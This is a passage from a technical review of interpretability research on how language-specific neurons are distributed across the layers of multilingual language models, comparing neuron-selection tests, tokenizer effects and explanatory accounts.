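At 0.95 the curve is almost flat near the first layer, so the early rise for Spanish has nearly disappeared by 3 billion parameters. If the trend continued, BLOOM 7B might have no early cluster for Spanish under the AP test either. But English shows no trend, and neither do the lowest-AP units for most languages. The test is also stricter in larger models, which alone could produce a trend. Neither paper ran its test on the other's BLOOM models. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement comes from model size and how much from the test.

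### Llama-3.1 and other newer models

Studies since 2025 have mostly used LAPE and find few language-specific neurons in the early layers of newer models. *Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to 21 languages and found most of Llama-3.1-8B's language-specific neurons in layers 17 to 28, counting from zero. Layers 0 to 15 have few, with slightly more around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The paper reports similar profiles for Mistral-Nemo-12B and for two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a model family built to cover 23 languages.

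The change is clearest for the seven languages Tang and colleagues used. By the counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B hold about 1% of the neurons LAPE selects, whereas the first two layers of LLaMA-2 7B have 26% of the entries.

When results come from different papers, apparent differences between models may be due to differences in procedure. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) largely rules this out by running LAPE on four models with the same six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) and 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had their language-specific neurons mainly in the upper layers, while LLaMA-2 7B had a second, smaller peak in its first layers. Because all four models were tested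 the same way, a change of test doesn't explain why the other three lack the early peak. The peak in LLaMA-2 also doesn't depend on Tang and colleagues' choice of languages, since their set included only two of these six.

The Qwen result deserves less weight than the others. Namazifard and Galke aimed to select 1% of each model's neurons, and their totals for the two Llama models and Gemma match that. Their total for Qwen2.5-7B is 1,004, only about 0.2% of its roughly 530,000 feed-forward neurons. A smaller selection could miss a cluster of moderately selective neurons in the early layers.

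They call LLaMA-2 a monolingual model and the other three multilingual, but the evidence that multilingual training explains the difference is mixed. BLOOM 7B fits this explanation because it is multilingual and has no early cluster. XGLM is multilingual but does have an early cluster, although the evidence for that cluster comes from other tests. Llama-3.1 is hard to classify, since only about 5% of its training data is in languages other than English, according to *Language Arithmetics*. It also differs from LLaMA-2 in its vocabulary and amount of training data, and comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of multilingual training.

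*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that change a model's output language, includes a LAPE profile of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 32 languages. The number of language-specific neurons rises sharply from layer 16, and most are in layers 24 to 28. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to have restored an early cluster.

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) used twelve languages with less training data, including Welsh, Nepali and Georgian, and kept the lowest-scoring 5% of neurons instead of 1%. Most were still in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Aya-Expanse-8B. A 1% cutoff could miss early neurons that only just fail to qualify, but if there were many of them, the 5% cutoff should have included them. Both studies come from the same institutions as *Language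 Arithmetics* and share its basic method, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

Some of the evidence for smaller models is about sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a layer's output as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapted LAPE to these features in Llama 3.2 1B. Out of about two million features, it found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

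Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, so the early layers are short only of features for single languages. However, the method required a feature to be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts. This excludes features that respond to one word or character, which may be the kind that the first layers contain. Ordinary neurons selected with LAPE have a similar distribution in the same model, according to the paper, but LAPE also has a firing-rate threshold.

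*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which used a method outside this group, found language-related neurons throughout the model in its antonym task. This suggests that the middle layers contain more of them than the profiles imply. The result doesn't contradict the LAPE counts, because a neuron can matter for such a task without being among the most selective 1% on ordinary text. For the same reason, a low count in a layer is poor evidence that the layer does nothing specific to a language.

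### The late cluster is better supported

In the table below, "early" means that language-specific neurons are more concentrated in the first few layers than in the middle ones, and "late" means the same for roughly the last third of the layers.

| Model | Test | Languages | Early cluster | Late cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 1.7B | Ten most active neurons | Czech, English | Yes for Czech, no for English | Yes for Czech, no for English |
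| XGLM 564M, 1.7B, 2.9B | AP | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| BLOOM 560M, 1.7B, 3B | AP | 6 | Yes, except German | Yes |
| BLOOM 7B | LAPE | 6 | No | Yes |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 13B | AP | 6 | Yes for Chinese, Japanese and English; no for Spanish; mixed for French and German | Yes |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 13B, 70B | LAPE | 7 (another 6 for 7B) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 6 to 32 | No, apart from small bumps | Yes |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, Aya-Expanse-8B and 32B | LAPE | 21 | No | Yes |
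| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B | LAPE | 6 | No | Yes |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE and overlap | 7 | Yes, but weak | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | LAPE on neurons and features | 15 | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | LAPE on features | 15 | No | Yes |

The evidence for clustering in the last layers is much stronger than for clustering in the first. Every model in the table, whether trained mostly on English or designed to be multilingual, has a late cluster under at least one test. But "last few layers" is often too narrow a description. In BLOOM 7B the count is highest in the very last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it peaks three or four layers before the end, and in LLaMA-2 70B a large share of the French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons lie about twenty layers before the end.

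Whether language-specific neurons cluster in the early layers depends on the model, the language and the test. Among the models with published LAPE counts, only the LLaMA-2 family has a strong early cluster. The evidence for an early cluster in XGLM and the smaller BLOOM models comes from tests that are more likely to pick up neurons for common words, and LAPE might give a different profile. In LLaMA-2, the AP test finds an early cluster for Chinese but not for Spanish. Any explanation of the early cluster has to account for its near absence in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers as LLaMA-2 7B and comes from the same developer.

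## The explanations and what each predicts

Researchers usually explain the clustering with an encode, process, decode account, in which the early layers turn each language into shared meaning, the middle layers work on that meaning, and the late layers turn it back into words. The vocabulary account attributes the clustering to tokens, which are tied to particular languages at both ends of the network. The measurement account attributes part of the clustering to how researchers count neurons.

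### Encoding, processing and decoding

The stage account goes back to *First Align, then Predict*, in which Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) studied multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. BERT is an encoder that doesn't write text. Each position can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, and the model learns by filling in hidden words. Users then fine-tune it (train it further) on a task such as labelling parts of speech. After fine-tuning on English examples alone, it can often do the task in other languages too. Muller and colleagues investigated which layers make this possible.

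Muller and colleagues replaced the trained weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, fine-tuned the model in one language, and tested it in that language and others. With layers 1 and 2 randomized, a grammatical parser trained on English lost 0.96 points on English and an average of 15.77 points on other languages. With layers 11 and 12 randomized, it lost 0.09 points on English and gained 1.00 on the others. Unfamiliar text in general did not cause the large loss, since in a related run randomizing the first two layers lowered the score by 0.91 points on English literature and 5.82 on French text. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers form a predictor specific to the task but not to the language.

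This picture has no decoding stage, but the tasks didn't need one, since grammatical labels are the same in every language. The model's vectors for a sentence and its translation became more similar up to layer 5 and less similar after it. The similarity fell even after fine-tuning, when the model only had to produce labels, so the fall may not be a sign of decoding, even though BERT's original training requires it to predict words.

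Kojima and colleagues added the third stage in 2024. They argued that an encoder may only need to abstract from its input, while a decoder also has to recover language-specific information to produce text. As a possible interpretation of their layer profiles, they suggest that the first few layers turn each language's words and syntax into language-independent meaning, and the last few turn that meaning back into the words and syntax of the target language.

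Tang and colleagues describe the middle layers differently, suggesting that the early layers have already brought all languages into the semantic space of a high-resource language such as English. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, proposing that models interpret and solve non-English questions in English, then answer in the original language. When they decoded each layer's vectors into tokens, the tokens from the middle layers were mostly English, even for questions in other languages.

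The middle layers are language-neutral in one version of this explanation and English-based in another. Wendler and colleagues propose something in between, a concept space biased towards English. The English version may not apply to every model, since *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) notes that English-centred processing varies with architecture and training.

The profile of Hindi or French neurons can't distinguish the two versions. If the middle layers represent every sentence in English terms, a neuron there fires on both English and Hindi text, so LAPE classifies it as shared. The number of English neurons is more informative, because English text would need little conversion if the middle layers already used English terms. Tang and colleagues similarly speculate that LLaMA-2 70B has so few English-specific neurons because a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its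 own.

Researchers still use this account as a working assumption. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) divide each model into thirds and assign encoding to the first, meaning to the second and decoding to the last. They also cite work arguing that language-specific and language-neutral representations can coexist in the same layers, which a strict division into stages would rule out.

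One weakness of this account is that researchers have cited opposite patterns in the early layers as support for it. Tang and colleagues cite the language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2's early layers, while *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* cites the many features shared by nine or more languages in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. If both patterns count as support, findings from the early layers can't test the account. Tang and colleagues' version is easier to test because they claim that conversion requires more language-specific neurons.

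### Similarity between translations

Tang and colleagues support their version mainly by comparing the similarity between translations at each layer with the number of language-specific neurons there. They gave LLaMA-2 70B texts with the same meaning in several languages, took one vector per text at each layer, and averaged the similarity between translations. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, then gradually falls to a small value. It is high where language-specific neurons are few and low where they are common. They infer that these neurons are needed in the early layers to map languages into a shared space, and in the late layers to map meaning onto each language's vocabulary.

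The curves fit this explanation, but they also fit others. If the French and Chinese vectors in a layer are far apart, many directions separate the two languages, and a neuron that reads one of those directions will fire more on one language than on the other, whatever it writes to the stream. Low similarity would then make neurons selective even if they convert nothing. Selective neurons could also cause the low similarity, since a neuron that writes to the stream only on French text may push the French vectors away from those of other languages. Or a layer's nearness to the tokens could cause both the low similarity and the selectivity.

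Any two quantities that differ between the middle of a network and its ends will be correlated across layers. An 80-layer model also provides far fewer than 80 independent observations, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream it receives.

Neurons that align languages should be most common in layers where the similarity between languages is rising, while neurons that merely reflect differences in their input should be most common where it is low. Both explanations therefore predict a cluster in the first layers of LLaMA-2 70B, where similarity is low and rising. BLOOM 7B would be a better test, because LAPE selects no neurons in its first four layers. If similarity rises in those layers anyway, alignment doesn't depend on a cluster of such neurons.

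Another problem with average similarity is that it can be high simply because all the vectors in a layer, including those for unrelated sentences, point in roughly the same direction. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) reduces this problem by counting how often a sentence and its translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the set.

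### Tokens at both ends

Kojima and colleagues left the embedding and unembedding out of their count because these are plainly language-specific. The vocabulary account applies the same reasoning to the neighbouring layers, where representations are still close to tokens. A neuron there that responds to a direction common to many French tokens will be specific to French, whether the representations in the middle layers are language-neutral, English or divided by language.

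Research on detokenization, in which a model reassembles words from their tokens, suggests how this could work at the input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that all transformer language models have four overlapping stages, the first of which is detokenization.

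*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found a two-step mechanism in twelve models from eight families. Attention first brings in a signal from the earlier pieces of the word, then the feed-forward block combines it with the vector of the current piece. The experiments artificially split words that have their own token. It is still unknown whether the mechanism also handles words without one, as is usual for Hindi in a vocabulary built mostly from English.

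Detokenization can occur in a monolingual model, but most words belong to one language, so in a multilingual model many of the neurons that reassemble words would respond to only one language. However, LAPE's threshold excludes neurons for single words, so the vocabulary account can explain the early cluster that LAPE finds in LLaMA-2 only if there are neurons that fire on roughly half of a language's tokens. In Hindi, a neuron that responds to any fragment of a Devanagari letter could fire that often. It is less clear what kind of neuron could do so in French, which shares its alphabet and many of its tokens with English.

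### Effects of the counting method

According to the measurement account, a profile partly reflects where in the network a test is sensitive. LAPE may distort the profile by using a single firing-rate threshold or by relying on the gate's sign, a choice that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* criticizes. In the moderate form of the account, such choices raise or lower the peaks, while in the strong form they can make neurons spread evenly through the model look clustered.

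Measurement can make English neurons look scarcer than they are, but it probably explains only part of their shortage in Llama-3.1-8B. LAPE misses the many English neurons in that model that switch off on English text. Even with the overlap test, which can detect those neurons, English has less than half the share it would have if neurons were split evenly among the seven languages.

Zhao and colleagues provide some support for the strong form. They switched off one unit (a row or column of a weight matrix) at a time and measured how much the layer's output changed. A unit counted as specific to a language if this effect exceeded a fixed threshold on every document in that language. In Mistral-7B, the number of such units fell in the middle layers for attention but stayed roughly constant across layers for the feed-forward blocks. By this test, language-specific neurons don't cluster at the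 ends. But the published criterion doesn't require a unit to be unimportant in other languages, so units that matter for all text can pass it, and these may keep the count up in the middle layers.

### Predictions that could separate them

The table gives what each account predicts in its clearest form. For the measurement account, this is the strong form.

| Change or test | Encode, process, decode | Vocabulary | Measurement |
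|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer tokenizer | Both clusters remain, because languages still need conversion | The early cluster shrinks for languages that the old tokenizer split heavily | No change unless firing rates change |
| Romanized text | Mostly the same neurons respond, except perhaps in the first layers | Different neurons respond near both ends | No clear prediction |
| Classifier for language in the middle layers | Fails if the middle is completely neutral, but may succeed otherwise | No clear prediction | Succeeds, using neurons that the tests miss |
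| Training only the outer layers on a new language | Nearly as good as training every layer | Works, mostly through the embedding, the unembedding and the layers next to them | No better than training as many middle layers |
| Encoder models | Late cluster only if the model has to produce words | Same | Late cluster wherever the test is sensitive, whatever the output |
| Another neuron test on the same model | Similar profile | Similar profile | Different profile |

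The experiment by von Rad and colleagues is suited to testing the first row of the table. They train one-billion-parameter models that differ only in their 64,000-entry tokenizers. The "starved" tokenizer divides its entries among 419 languages, and the "fair" one among the five languages under study. If both models train on the same number of tokens, though, the one whose tokenizer splits words more finely sees less text. The predictions also differ only in degree, because whole words may be easier to convert than fragments.

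Romanization changes a text's script but not its language, so it can show which of the two a neuron responds to. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) studies this question using units selected with LAPE. But romanizing Hindi can also considerably reduce the number of tokens, so a change in how neurons respond could come from either the script or the token count.

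A classifier that can identify the language from middle-layer activations would refute only the most extreme version of the stage account, in which those layers keep no information about the language. The late layers have no direct access to the original tokens, only to information that has passed through the middle layers, at the current position or, through attention, at earlier ones. A model that reliably continues Hindi text in Hindi must therefore keep some information about the language in its middle layers.

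The prediction about outer layers comes from Salim, Ku and Pao (2026), in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*. They reason that a new language requires new input and output stages but can reuse the concepts in between. To test this, they train a model on Javanese or Sundanese, updating only the layers near the input, near the output or at both ends. They train the embedding with the early layers and the unembedding with the late ones, so separating the stage account from the vocabulary account would take another run that trains only those two matrices.

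Whether an encoder has a cluster of language-specific neurons in its last layers probably depends on what it outputs. Multilingual BERT predicts words during pretraining but may produce only labels after fine-tuning, so both accounts allow for a late cluster before fine-tuning. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be more informative than comparing an encoder with a decoder, although fine-tuning may leave many of the language-specific neurons where they were.

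### How the accounts fit together

The vocabulary account may explain why encoding and decoding are necessary. Languages use different tokens, so a model that shares knowledge between them has to convert those tokens into a common representation and back. Measurement effects are compatible with either account, since they change how many neurons a test counts, not what the neurons do.

For the middle layers to have few language-specific neurons, the languages must also share neurons there. Language-bound tokens alone don't guarantee this. A network could in principle contain separate English and Hindi models side by side, each with its own neurons in every layer. Its tokens would be as language-bound as LLaMA-2's, but its language-specific neurons would be spread evenly across the layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2025)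 describes both very similar features across languages and language-specific decoding in the later layers.

The middle layers can also share meaning across languages without an early cluster of language-specific neurons. Training could place the vectors for "flower" and its translations close together in the embedding table, and attention or neurons that serve many languages could do the rest of the conversion. The near absence of an early cluster in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore evidence against Tang and colleagues' claim that conversion needs many language-specific neurons, but not against the broader claim that the early layers convert languages into shared meaning.

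## The first layers and the tokenizer

Before a model can match फूल with "flower", it needs a vector for the whole word फूल, but the embedding table may have vectors only for fragments of it. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) measured this fragmentation for 111 languages on the tokenizer of Qwen3, a successor to Qwen2.5. Odia, an Indian language, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. The first layers therefore have more fragments to combine in some languages than in others. It would support the vocabulary account if the early language-specific neurons were found to combine these fragments.

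### Joining word pieces

Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the last piece of a word is the first position where the model can combine all the pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether it does so there. They fed LLaMA-2 7B English Wikipedia text, took the vector at the last piece of a word, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, the model failed to repeat the word with a vector from any layer.

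Attention from a word's last piece to the preceding piece was strong in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward blocks mattered too. Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token, split them into pieces, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made almost no difference.

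In the same model, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* separated the role of attention, which brings in information about the earlier piece, from that of the feed-forward block, which combines it with the current one. One experiment used pairs of split words with the same ending, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The researchers ran the model on "err" + "or" but replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the one from "po" + "or". This moved the vector near the end of the network closer to the one the model normally computes for "poor", closing 53% of the gap. For pairs that shared their first piece instead, swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the feed-forward output closed 53%.

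Words split into more pieces take a few more layers to assemble. In LLaMA-2 7B, a two-piece word is mostly complete by the third layer and a six-piece word by the seventh. With some splits, the model fails to assemble the word at all. It handles "ad" + "vanced" well, but after "advance" + "d" it continues as if "d" had started a new word.

Mehta and colleagues found that models often build words up gradually. Their example is the name "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". The vector at "ay" decodes as "Lay" in the first layer, and the vector at "la" decodes as "Layla" in the fifth. They saw the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) shows that models can rebuild words even from single characters, and that early-layer attention between characters of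 the same word helps them do so.

Most of this evidence is from English, but Kaplan and colleagues also tested Arabic. They added whole Arabic words to LLaMA-2 7B's vocabulary and derived each new entry from the vector the model had assembled from the word's pieces. The model correctly predicted the new tokens 40% of the time, compared with 12% when the entries were averages of the pieces. So a model trained mostly on English can combine the pieces of at least some Arabic words into usable vectors.

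### Token detectors

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines what makes neurons in the early layers fire in OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters, trained mostly on English text. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so each neuron is either on or off.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated across over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, though some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the network, where many of the other neurons responded to just a few tokens.

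A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each activated it at least 95% of the time it appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors among more than two million neurons. One in layer 5 responded to "weather" in its various spellings, and one in layer 10 responded to "he", "him" and "himself". The detectors in each layer mostly covered tokens that detectors in earlier layers had not.

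More than 80% of the detectors wrote a vector pointing away from the tokens that triggered them. For example, the "weather" neuron lowered the score of "weather" and raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". This suggests that early neurons help turn a vector for the current token into one that predicts the next token. The exact figures may not hold for newer models with gated neurons, whose gates are often open.

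In a multilingual model, a neuron that detects a French word would fire almost only on French text, but on far too few tokens to pass LAPE's threshold of about 50%. Even a word as common as "he", together with its variants, makes up only a few percent of English text.

If the tokenizer splits a language finely, a neuron that detects a few very common word pieces could fire often enough to pass LAPE's threshold. Suppose a tokenizer has no entries for Hindi and falls back on single bytes. Each Devanagari character has three bytes. The first is always the same, the second has one of two values, and only the third varies widely. Three tokens would make up nearly two thirds of Hindi text. A neuron that fired on just those three would pass the threshold and also fit Voita and colleagues' definition of a token detector. A detector for three tokens would fire less often on Chinese, where the first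 byte of a common character has one of six values and the other two vary much more.

Byte fragments can't explain the French neurons in LLaMA-2's first layers, but these neurons may be responding to common French words a few tokens earlier. Attention runs before the feed-forward block, so the vector at "table" in "sur la table" can already contain information about "sur" and "la". A neuron that fires whenever a common French word has just occurred could therefore be active on half of all French tokens. Listing the contexts in which LLaMA-2's early neurons fire, as Voita and colleagues did for OPT, would show whether such neurons exist.

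The early cluster's location fits the idea that these neurons help assemble words. In LLaMA-2 7B, the cluster is almost entirely in the first two layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that switching off the feed-forward output in either of these layers damages the model's word assembly most. After the fourth layer, switching it off has almost no effect.

However, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern of word assembly in Llama-3-8B, and LAPE finds very few language-specific neurons in the early layers of its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B. So word assembly alone doesn't produce an early cluster. If the two are connected, some other difference must explain why only some models have the cluster, perhaps how much of the text needs assembling.

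### From Arabic fragments to shared features

Harrasse and colleagues studied how a fragmented language reaches the shared middle layers. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models, with about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages split the rest evenly. They trained one further model without English. They also trained four-layer models on simple stories and included Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

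The researchers used cross-layer transcoders to examine these models' internal computations. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then trace a path from the input tokens through a series of features to the prediction.

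For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues computed an entropy across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons, but without a minimum firing rate for each language. In the 12-layer models, average entropy was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6 (counting from zero). The four-layer models did not show it.

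The early scores are low because most features in the first layer, and to a lesser extent the next two, respond to a single token. A feature for one Arabic token counts as specific to Arabic, so the study includes early units that LAPE would exclude for firing too rarely. The scores also depend on the texts used to calculate them. Harrasse and colleagues report results for the 100 sequences on which each feature is most active. When they used a large general sample instead, the scores were higher, especially in the earliest layers. They suggest this is because features devoted mostly to one token also fire on unrelated ones.

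Arabic words needed the most reassembly, even though the tokenizer's training data had the same number of tokens from each language. The tokenizer split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. Of the Arabic pieces, 89% were fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. The Arabic for "radar" became "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so the first piece joined the article to the first letter of the noun. Harrasse and colleagues found that layers 0 to 3 mostly put such words back together. They attribute the fragmentation to the structure of Arabic words rather than to a shortage of Arabic vocabulary entries, because separate tests of the tokenizer showed no sign of a shortage.

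The study also measured how strongly the input tokens activate the features needed for the right answer, such as those that promote "sports" after "Football, cycling, baseball are all". The more the tokenizer split a language's words, the weaker this activation was, with a correlation of −0.82. With only five languages, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Arabic also differs from English in script and grammar, so splitting may not be the only cause.

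Despite this slower start, Arabic reached the same shared features as the other languages in layers 5 and 6. When the tokenizer kept words intact, features in the first layer sometimes connected words with their translations. Early layers can therefore do more than assemble words, and how early they connect translations seems to depend partly on how the tokenizer splits the text.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that some neurons move vectors from each language's own region into a shared one, and later back. The paper applied the AP test to feed-forward neurons alone and found that the neurons most closely tied to a language tended to be in the first and last layers, much like the proposed transfer neurons. Kojima and colleagues had left open whether feed-forward neurons alone show this pattern, because their counts also included attention outputs. But a similar distribution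 across layers doesn't show that the language-specific neurons are the ones that move the vectors.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Existing models differ in data, size and design as well as tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Von Rad and colleagues instead trained 39 models, each with 1.1 billion parameters and 16 layers. They trained 23 on a single language and 16 on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Besides the starved tokenizer for 419 languages and the fair one for five, they used one for 20 languages and a separate one for each language pair.

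They measured cross-lingual alignment with a score called MEXA, which uses sentences and their translations. At each layer, they computed a weighted average of the token vectors in each sentence and compared every English sentence with every sentence in the other language. If $S_{ij}(l)$ is the cosine similarity at layer $l$ between English sentence $i$ and German sentence $j$, the score is

$$\mu(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(S_{ii}(l) > \max_{j\neq i}\{S_{ij}(l),\,S_{ji}(l)\}\Big).$$

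The expression after the sum is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A pair counts only if the English sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other German sentence, and the translation is closer to it than to any other English sentence. A score of 0.90 means nine pairs in ten count. With 1,000 pairs of random vectors, the score would be about 0.0005.

Tokenizers for fewer languages gave higher alignment, mainly in layers 0 to 8. Alignment in layers 9 to 15 was already high with every tokenizer. For English and German, alignment first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, layer 12 with the 20-language one, layer 11 with the fair one and layer 10 with the two-language one. But French alignment changed little when the tokenizer went from 20 languages to five, and Chinese alignment fell when it went from five to two.

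The better tokenizers may have improved alignment simply by producing better models, since the same number of tokens held 20% to 48% more text with the fair tokenizer than with the starved one. To check this, von Rad and colleagues used 80 training checkpoints to estimate the effect at equal model quality. About three quarters of the gain in alignment remained. They treat this as a robustness check rather than proof, and trained each configuration only once.

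The experiment is good evidence that the tokenizer affects where the shared region begins, which fits the idea that early layers reach a common representation sooner when they have fewer fragments to join. However, von Rad and colleagues measured alignment and did not count language-specific neurons, and it isn't obvious how a fairer tokenizer would change that count. It might leave less work for these neurons, or the same conversion might happen in fewer layers, making the early cluster denser.

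Their closest evidence about neurons comes from a test of factual recall. For each fact, they switched off the 100 feed-forward neurons that contributed most in one language and measured how much this impaired recall of the same fact in the other language. They divided this by the impairment from switching off the other language's own top 100, after correcting both figures for the effect of switching off neurons tied to unrelated facts. The ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, and 0.56 and 0.33 with the two-language tokenizers. It hardly changed for Chinese. A better vocabulary can therefore lead two languages to share more of the neurons that store facts, but these aren't necessarily the neurons that LAPE would classify.

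The higher alignment did not make training on two languages more useful. Von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with one trained only on the partner language, using the same number of tokens in that language for both. Adding English helped French the most and made little difference to German, but it made predictions worse for Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with all four tokenizers, so a fairer vocabulary does not remove whatever separates Arabic and Chinese from English in these models.

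Besides how finely it splits words, a tokenizer can affect alignment through the tokens that languages share. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small bilingual models in which every word was split the same way. They varied only whether a token found in both languages had one shared row in the embedding table or a separate row for each language.

With no shared rows, tokens of similar meaning were still closer together at layer 6 than tokens of different meaning, but the effect was much weaker than with full sharing. After further training on English examples of a three-way reasoning task, the English–Spanish model with full sharing scored 75% in Spanish, and the one with no sharing scored 43%, not far above chance. These results are compatible with the transfer results of von Rad and colleagues, whose tokenizers all allowed the two languages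 to share tokens and who measured transfer by how well the models predicted text.

A larger share of the tokenizer's training data does not always help a language either. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 tokenizers. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training data made the model worse at predicting it. But giving languages with little text a larger share than usual also made the model worse at predicting them, especially when it had to see the same text repeatedly.

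### A possible reason for BLOOM's missing early cluster

Tang and colleagues found no language-specific neurons in the first four layers of BLOOM 7B, whose vocabulary is nearly eight times as large as LLaMA-2's. More words probably have their own token in BLOOM, which would leave its first layers with fewer words to assemble from fragments. Fewer fragments would also be common enough for a detector to fire on half of a language's tokens.

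The same explanation could apply to newer models. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Aya-Expanse all have vocabularies of more than 120,000 entries, and none of them shows a strong early cluster when measured with LAPE. XGLM may be a counterexample, since it has about 256,000 entries and an early cluster. But the evidence for that cluster comes from tests that are more likely than LAPE to pick up word detectors.

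BLOOM also differs from LLaMA-2 in how it represents word order. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that LLaMA-2 and other models with rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors according to their position, assemble words within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position take five to ten layers. BLOOM uses a third method and falls in between, with longer words taking more layers. Slower assembly could spread an early cluster over more layers, but it doesn't easily explain the complete absence of one. The difference in position encoding also can't account for Llama-3.1-8B, which uses rotary encoding as LLaMA-2 does.

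The vocabulary explanation is so far untested. One quick check would be to use LAPE to count the language-specific neurons in each layer of Mistral-7B, which, like LLaMA-2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. A strong cluster in the early layers would support the explanation. A better test would be to count language-specific neurons in the models that von Rad and colleagues have released, because the models for a given language pair differ only in their tokenizer.

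## Whether the neurons respond to a language or to its script

A neuron that fires on Hindi text and little else could be detecting Hindi or only the Devanagari script. LAPE can't distinguish the two if Hindi is the only language in the comparison that uses Devanagari. The difference matters for explaining the layer profile because the vocabulary account would explain script detectors near both ends, where the script is identifiable from the input tokens and the output tokens have to be in the right script. Detecting a language from its words usually takes more context, and the first layer or two have little context to use.

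### The same sentences in two scripts

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues separated language from script in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) by changing the script and keeping the words. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using translated sentences in eleven languages. For the nine languages with non-Latin scripts, they used an automatic transliterator to romanize the text both with and without diacritics (marks such as the line over the u in "phūl"). They ran LAPE separately on the native text and on each romanized version, kept the most selective 1% of neurons each time, and compared the lists.

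They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose LAPE finds 100 neurons for Hindi in Devanagari and 100 for romanized Hindi, with 40 on both lists. Together the lists contain 160 different neurons, so the similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. Two equally long lists that share half their neurons score only 0.33.

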